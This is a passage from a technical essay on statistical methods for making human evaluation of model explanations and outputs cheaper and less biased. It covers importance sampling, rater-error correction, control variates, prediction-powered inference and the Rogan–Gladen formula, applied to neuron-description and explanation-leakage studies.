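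A task of 15 images cost $0.06, including fees, or $0.004 per image. Having three people label all 50,000 images in the dataset would therefore cost $600 for one description of one neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million. (At $600 each, that would pay for about 1,700 descriptions.)

These prices are for quick work by non-specialists. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that a task took 15 seconds, which works out to about $12 an hour for the worker and one second per image. Predicting a model's answer from an explanation takes much longer, and a surgeon or an astrophysicist would expect much higher pay.

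### Choosing which images people see

Labelling a random subset doesn't work well because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them, which would make a correlation impossible to calculate.

Oikarinen and colleagues use importance sampling, which deliberately picks informative items more often and then corrects for having done so. The most informative images are those that contribute most to the correlation, such as images that strongly activate the neuron and also show the concept. The activations are known in advance, but whether an image shows the concept is what people are being paid to decide. The researchers therefore let SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, make a preliminary guess. The probability of choosing image x is:

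q(x) = 0.8 × (probability based on the activation and SigLIP's guess) + 0.2 × p(x)

Each chosen image then gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability under uniform sampling, 1 in 50,000. An image ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts one-tenth as much, so that images of lizards don't appear more common than they are. The uniform part gives every image some chance of selection, including those on which SigLIP is wrong, and keeps any weight from exceeding 5.

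Sampling with SigLIP's preliminary guesses as a proxy reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. The method helps most where the proxy is already reliable, which is where a human check is least needed. For concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, the average error of a score based on 180 images fell from 68% to 9%. The error stayed at 27% for concepts on which SigLIP performed close to chance.

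### Correcting for rater errors

The workers' labels were wrong about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, errors at that rate would produce far more false positives than correct detections. If the error rate were the same for every image, a worker who labelled the whole dataset would correctly mark about 38 of the 50 lizards and wrongly mark almost 11,500 other images. A majority vote of three workers would still wrongly mark about 6,700.

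Oikarinen and colleagues calculate the probability that an image shows the concept instead of taking a majority vote. They use Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior, which is the probability assigned before anyone rates the image. With a prior of 5% and three raters who each err 23% of the time, three "yes" ratings give a probability of 66%, but two out of three give only 15%. A majority vote would count the concept as present in both cases. The prior can also come from SigLIP and differ from image to image.

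This method cut the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3. Together with importance sampling, it made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. The final study covered five ways of describing neurons, with 100 neurons from each model, 180 images per description and three raters per image. Evaluating the 1,000 descriptions cost $2,160. Uniform sampling with majority votes would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy, and labelling every image would have cost $600,000. The expected error of a single description's score was still about 20% with SigLIP's prior and 25% without it.

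The savings are uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported savings of a factor of 150 instead of 40. It estimated the workers' error rate at 13% from tests on five neurons, while the later version used ten neurons and found 23%.

Another problem with using SigLIP's predictions as the prior is that the resulting "human" score partly reflects those predictions. The importance weights correct for SigLIP's role in choosing images, but nothing removes its influence on the labels. Linear Explanations, the method that scored highest, also uses SigLIP to produce its descriptions. On one of the two models, its average score was 0.245 with the SigLIP prior, against 0.157 for the runner-up. With the same prior for every image, the scores were 0.102 and 0.093, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Including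 a proxy's predictions may be a good way to save money when scoring descriptions, but the resulting scores can't provide an independent check on the proxy.

Using better raters is an alternative to using better statistics. When three of the researchers labelled images for the ten test neurons, their kappa was 0.774, compared with 0.395 for the crowd. If a specialist erred 8% of the time, a majority vote of about five crowd workers would match one specialist, so it would be worth paying the specialist up to five times as much as a worker. This assumes that the workers' mistakes are unrelated. Adding more workers won't help if they all lack the same medical knowledge.

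### Sampling by the proxy's own label

Hase and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea by balancing their sample on T5's labels. Only 3% of the human explanations on SNLI were non-leaking by those labels, so a random sample would have needed about 2,500 items, or 7,500 responses, to include 75 non-leaking explanations. A balanced sample needs only 150 items, or 450 responses.

A balanced sample suits LAS particularly well because the metric weights leaking and non-leaking explanations equally. Given the spread of gains in the expert study, a balanced sample of 150 would estimate LAS to within about 8 points, compared with about 24 points for a random sample of the same size.

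Estimates for the whole dataset, such as the leakage error rates, require weighting each item by its group's share of the data divided by that group's share of the sample. In a balanced sample of human explanations on SNLI, non-leaking items would get a weight of 0.06 (0.03/0.5) and leaking items 1.94 (0.97/0.5). These unequal weights reduce precision, so an overall average from the 150 items would be only about as precise as one from 80 randomly chosen items.

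Reweighting also requires knowing each item's probability of being sampled. Hase and colleagues describe their sample only as "roughly balanced" across T5's labels. Their tables give the total for each label only across both datasets and both sources combined, but the right weights differ by dataset and source. Recording the sampling probabilities during sampling takes no extra work and would let later researchers combine the expert labels with T5's labels for the rest of the data.

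## Can a few expert labels correct the proxy?

Researchers may want to estimate the average of a human judgement over a whole dataset, such as the share of explanations that leak for an expert. The average of the proxy labels is easy to get and precise, but it may be biased. Averaging a few hundred expert labels on randomly chosen items avoids this bias but gives a less precise estimate. Several statistical methods combine the two, using the expert labels to remove the proxy's bias and the proxy labels to add precision. The amount of expert work they save depends mainly on how well the two sets of labels correlate, and T5's labels don't correlate very well with the experts'.

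### Control variates

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied one of these methods to systems that summarise news articles or answer questions. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge the outputs and compared the judgments with automatic metrics such as ROUGE-L, which rewards an output for containing the words of a reference text in the same order.

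On MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset, ROUGE-L gave low scores to most of the correct answers:

| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to the workers | 285 | 815 |
| Incorrect according to the workers | 19 | 336 |

One system defined onomatopoeia as naming something "by a vocal imitation of the sound associated with it". This correct answer scored only 0.23 because the reference used different words. If every score above 0.5 counted as correct, 21% of the answers would pass, while the workers accepted 76%.

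Such a metric can still help. Suppose the outputs that people judged have higher ROUGE-L scores than the rest. We can find this out by running the metric on every output. If the metric correlates with human judgment, the human average for the sample is probably too high as well and should be lowered a little. Statisticians call a quantity used this way a control variate.

To work out the size of the adjustment, let f(z) be the average judgment that an unlimited number of people would give output z. Judgments vary for two reasons. Outputs differ in quality, which contributes a variance of σ_f², and people disagree about the same output, which contributes σ_a². The plain average of n judgments, each on a randomly chosen output, has the variance:

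(σ_f² + σ_a²) / n

Now rescale the metric g so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over all the outputs. The control variates estimator averages y − αg(z) instead of y, where y is one person's judgment. Subtracting αg(z) doesn't bias the result, because g averages zero over the full set. The variance becomes:

(σ_f² + σ_a² − 2α × Cov(f,g) + α²) / n

This is smallest when α = Cov(f,g), which equals ρσ_f, where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the metric and f. Substituting that value leaves [σ_f²(1 − ρ²) + σ_a²] / n. Dividing the plain average's variance by this one, and writing γ for the relative annotator noise σ_a²/σ_f², gives what Chaganty and colleagues call data efficiency:

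data efficiency = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

An efficiency of 2 means that half as many human judgments give the same precision. A metric can't predict disagreements between annotators, so γ limits the efficiency. For correctness on MS MARCO, γ was 0.95, so even a perfect metric (ρ = 1) would have an efficiency of only about 2.05. For one of the systems, the correlation was 0.31, which gives an efficiency of 1.05.

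Chaganty and colleagues measured efficiencies of about 1.08 to 1.15, which reduce the cost by 7–13%. They also prove that no other unbiased estimator using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance, so larger savings require a better metric or less noisy human judgments. When workers edited a summary to fix its faults instead of rating its overall quality, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. However, editing a summary cost more than twice as much as rating it, and it measures something slightly different.

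### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a more general form of the idea that also works for medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. For an average, with n labelled items and N unlabelled ones, the estimate is:

(average proxy label on the N unlabelled items) − (average of proxy label minus human label on the n labelled items)

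If the proxy is 10 points too high on average, the correction estimated from the expert labels will be about 10 points, and subtracting it from the proxy average cancels the bias. This works however bad the proxy is, provided that the labelled items are a random sample of the same population. Survey statisticians had long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

The result is unbiased, but it isn't always more precise than the human labels alone. When N is large, the estimate's variance is roughly the variance of the differences between proxy and human labels, divided by n. For example-level LAS in the expert study, those differences have a variance of 0.468, while the experts' scores have a variance of 0.264. Plain prediction-powered inference would therefore need about 78% more expert labels than ignoring T5 would for the same precision.

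*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the proxy an adjustable weight λ:

(human average on labelled items) + λ × (proxy average on unlabelled items − proxy average on labelled items)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the proxy, and setting it to 1 gives the plain version. With a large N, the best λ is the covariance of the human and proxy labels divided by the variance of the proxy labels. For LAS at the example level, the best λ is 0.24, so one point of gain from T5 counts for about a quarter of a point. The result is the control variates estimator again, with the metric on its original scale.

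*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a simple rule from it. The share of human labels saved is about r², where r is the Pearson correlation between the human and proxy labels. The rule agrees with the data efficiency formula because annotator noise weakens the observed correlation, making r² equal to ρ²/(1 + γ).

| Quantity to estimate | r | Expert labels saved |
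|---|---|---|
| Average example-level LAS, expert sample | 0.29 | 8% |
| Leakage rate, expert sample | 0.505 | 25% |
| Leakage rate, human explanations on CommonsenseQA | 0.44 | 19% |
| Leakage rate, human explanations on SNLI | 0.24 | 6% |

(The correlations in the last two rows are the rough estimates for the full datasets.)

An 8% saving is very little. Researchers who also used T5's labels would still need about 1,650 expert responses to estimate the average gain as precisely as 1,800 expert responses do alone. The saving is smaller when the unlabelled pool is limited, because r² must then be multiplied by N/(n + N), the fraction of questions that are unlabelled. With 150 of the 950 CommonsenseQA questions labelled, the saving falls from 8% to 7%.

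A better simulator would save more expert labels, but noise in the experts' scores would still limit the saving. If the reliability of those scores were 0.35, even a perfect simulator would save only 35%. The saving can be much larger when each human score averages many answers. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, a language model's scores for features correlated with human accuracy (Pearson r = 0.75). At that correlation, estimating the average interpretability of a large set of features would require people to test about 56% fewer of them.

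Correcting LAS is more complicated than correcting an average gain, because an expert would also sort the explanations into leaking and non-leaking groups differently from the proxy. For LAS₀, researchers could correct the total gain on non-leaking explanations and the number of those explanations separately, then divide the total by the number. They could do the same for LAS₁ with leaking explanations. They would need each item's gain and leakage label together, which the experts produced but the paper doesn't report.

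### How much do better metrics save?

Gao and colleagues use the squared correlation to choose between automatic metrics for machine translation. Their Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR) measures how much human annotation a metric saves when comparing two systems. For each pair of systems, they take the differences in human score and in metric score on each input, correlate the two sets of differences, and square the result. PPSR is the average over all pairs. A value of 0.4 means a comparison needs about 40% fewer human-scored inputs. Squaring removes the sign, so a metric that consistently prefers the worse translation can also have a high PPSR. Such a metric would be useless by itself, but the human labels reveal the direction of its error.

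Prediction-powered comparisons were tested on six translation datasets by repeatedly hiding most of the human scores. GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, produced very narrow 95% confidence intervals when used alone, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference. Combining GEMBA with human scores raised that share to nearly 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone. Adding BLEU to the human scores also narrowed the intervals, but much less than adding MetricX, a stronger metric.

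PPSR also distinguished between metrics better than existing measures. On the Japanese–English data, it found significant differences between 500 of the 595 pairs of metrics, compared with 389 for the usual system-level Pearson correlation. The Pearson correlation had only 17 data points, one for each system, while PPSR used the scores for every input.

For LAS, the corresponding question is whether T5 and the experts agree about how much more one method's explanation helps than another's on the same question. The published tables don't include this correlation, which could be higher or lower than 0.29. A new expert study could measure it by having people simulate both methods on the same questions. Using the same questions would probably also make the comparison more precise. In the translation data, using different inputs for the two systems raised the variance of prediction-powered estimates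 by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

### A limit on automatic judges

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if its labels are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers. The result covers yes/no scores, such as whether an answer is correct.

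High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. For example, suppose that a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge flags all 10 wrong answers along with 10 correct ones. Its correlation with the truth is then 0.67, and the saving is 44%. At worst, the judge approves every answer. It still agrees with the truth on 90 answers but saves nothing.

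Without a correction, such a judge can also reverse a ranking. This can happen on a yes/no task when several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some that it gets wrong. The best of these models disagrees with the judge most often, so it receives the lowest score.

In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that savings of more than half the expert labels were rare and occurred when strong models judged much weaker ones. Judges have improved greatly since then, but so have the models they evaluate, and the limit depends on how the two compare. The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task. T5's labels fall well short of it in any case, since saving half the expert labels would require a correlation of 0.71.

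### Correcting the leakage rate

The correction for verification bias lowered T5's leakage rate for the human explanations on CommonsenseQA from 85% to 81%. It uses how often the experts found a leak in explanations that T5 labelled leaking (88.3%) and non-leaking (40.7%):

0.85 × 0.883 + 0.15 × 0.407 ≈ 0.81

The size of the expert sample gives the result a margin of error of about 3 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, call this method "impute-then-average". It replaces every proxy label with the average human label for items of that kind, then averages the results. They show that for yes/no labels it is equivalent to PPI++ with the best λ.

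A more traditional correction goes in the other direction, from the human label to the proxy label. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. It uses the test's sensitivity q₁ (here, the share of truly leaking explanations that T5 labels leaking) and its specificity q₀ (the share of non-leaking explanations that T5 labels non-leaking). If θ is the true leakage rate, the share p that T5 labels leaking should be:

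p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the expert sample, q₁ is 341/428, or 0.797, and q₀ is 127/172, or 0.738. The estimated leakage rate is then:

θ = (0.85 + 0.738 − 1) / (0.738 + 0.797 − 1) = 0.588 / 0.535 ≈ 1.10

A leakage rate of 110% is impossible. The algebra is correct, but the sensitivity and specificity are wrong for the full dataset because Hase and colleagues balanced the sample on T5's labels. The sample therefore overrepresents leaks that T5 missed, which lowers T5's measured sensitivity to 80%. With that sensitivity, T5 would label only 80% of explanations as leaking even if all of them leaked. It labeled 85%, so the formula gives a rate above 100%.

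Balancing doesn't distort the 88.3% and 40.7% in the same way, because each is calculated only from explanations with the same T5 label. Including more explanations with the non-leaking label makes the 40.7% more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. If the researchers had balanced the sample on the experts' labels instead, these two shares would have been wrong, but the sensitivity and specificity would have been usable.

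The same sample gives very different answers depending on the method:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| T5's labels, uncorrected | 85% | 97% |
| Impute-then-average | 81% | 87% |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 81% | 87% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference, ignoring the balancing | 92% | 104% |
| Rogan–Gladen, ignoring the balancing | 110% | 132% |
| Rogan–Gladen, with reweighted sensitivity and specificity | 81% | 87% |

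Plain prediction-powered inference moves the estimate in the wrong direction. It adds 7 points because T5 found fewer leaks than the experts did in the balanced sample (64% against 71%), but T5 probably finds too many in the full datasets. An estimate of 104% or 110% is clearly wrong, but nobody would notice the mistake from an estimate of 92% alone.

Even with a random sample, the Rogan–Gladen formula is less precise than plain prediction-powered inference, which Chen, Lu and colleagues prove has a smaller variance in large samples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies errors when the judge is weak. With the figures from the expert sample, a one-point error in the numerator becomes an error of almost two points in the result.

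All these methods correct only an average. We can know that about 81% of the explanations leak without knowing which ones T5 mislabelled. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts individual scores instead. Its method, Bridge, assumes that a language model judge's score reflects the same underlying preference as people's scores, shifted by features such as the length of the response. A small set of human labels is enough to estimate the shifts and predict how a person would rate each item. This improved agreement with human ratings for six language models used as judges. But if the assumed relationship is wrong, the adjusted scores may be wrong too, whereas prediction-powered inference gives an unbiased average even when the proxy is useless.

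### Choosing which items to audit

Balancing on the proxy's labels is a simple way to choose in advance which items experts will label. A more flexible approach is to decide item by item as the labels come in. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026; a different Gao) send each item to a person with a probability proportional to how uncertain the human label still is, given the language models' annotations. They audit items at random until they have at least 30 human labels, then use the labels collected so far to estimate the uncertainty of each new item.

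As in Oikarinen and colleagues' importance sampling, weights correct for unequal chances of selection, and every item keeps some minimum chance. Without that minimum, the method could never detect an error that all the language models share.

The method also lets researchers stop collecting labels whenever the result is precise enough. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee if they check it repeatedly and decide when to stop based on what it shows. Gao, Hu and colleagues use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. On data from Chatbot Arena, they needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

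T5's leakage labels would benefit much less. The experts' labels are more uncertain where T5's label is "non-leaking", so the best rule is to audit those explanations about 1.5 times as often as the others. Estimating the leakage rate of human explanations on CommonsenseQA this way would take only about 3% fewer expert labels than a random sample combined with T5's labels. A sample split equally between T5's two labels would take about 29% more, although it is the better design for LAS. A yes-or-no label gives little indication of which items are hard, so a simulator that also output its confidence might reduce the number of expert labels further.

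*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking method in which an evaluation platform chooses which pair of models people compare next. Human votes alone can leave a ranking very uncertain. In October 2026, for example, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. Adding a language model's predictions and favouring cheaper comparisons reduced costs by up to 53% in experiments with synthetic data. But the paper proves that some random sampling must continue as long as the language model is an imperfect judge.

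### When the corrections fail

Using any of these methods requires knowing how items came to have human labels. The sample can favour some groups, but within each group the choice must be random, or at least have known probabilities. The 81% estimate doesn't quite meet this condition, because Hase and colleagues also balanced the sample on whether T5 guessed correctly from the input and explanation together. Missing labels can cause the same problem. If experts skipped the explanations they found confusing, the remaining labels would make the explanations look clearer than they are. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that when the chance of a label being missing depends on its value, every method gives biased results, including the plain average of the human labels.

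Song and colleagues also warn that using the same labels to train the predictor and to correct it makes the confidence intervals too narrow. T5 learned from the task models' answers, not from the 600 expert labels, so those labels are safe to use for a correction. They would not be safe if someone first trained T5 on them and then used them again to measure its remaining bias.

The labelled items must also come from the population that the estimate describes. T5 may make different errors on ST-RA's explanations than on human ones, and the 81% pools the two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that using one set of error rates for several models can bias the comparison between them. The reasoning models would need their own expert labels. So would any task model trained with feedback from the simulator, because of the risk of pragmatic drift.

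Finally, the human labels must measure the right thing, because the methods treat them as the truth. With the crowd ratings from the LAS study, prediction-powered inference would give a precise estimate of plausibility, not simulatability. The experts' leakage labels are much closer to what LAS needs, but they include lucky guesses. If the experts guessed at random among three answers whenever an explanation didn't leak, the true leakage rate L would satisfy L + (1 − L)/3 = 0.81, so L would be about 72%. The true rate would be higher than that if some explanations misled the experts. More labels of the same kind wouldn't show where between 72% and 81% the true rate lies, but letting the experts answer "cannot tell" would help.
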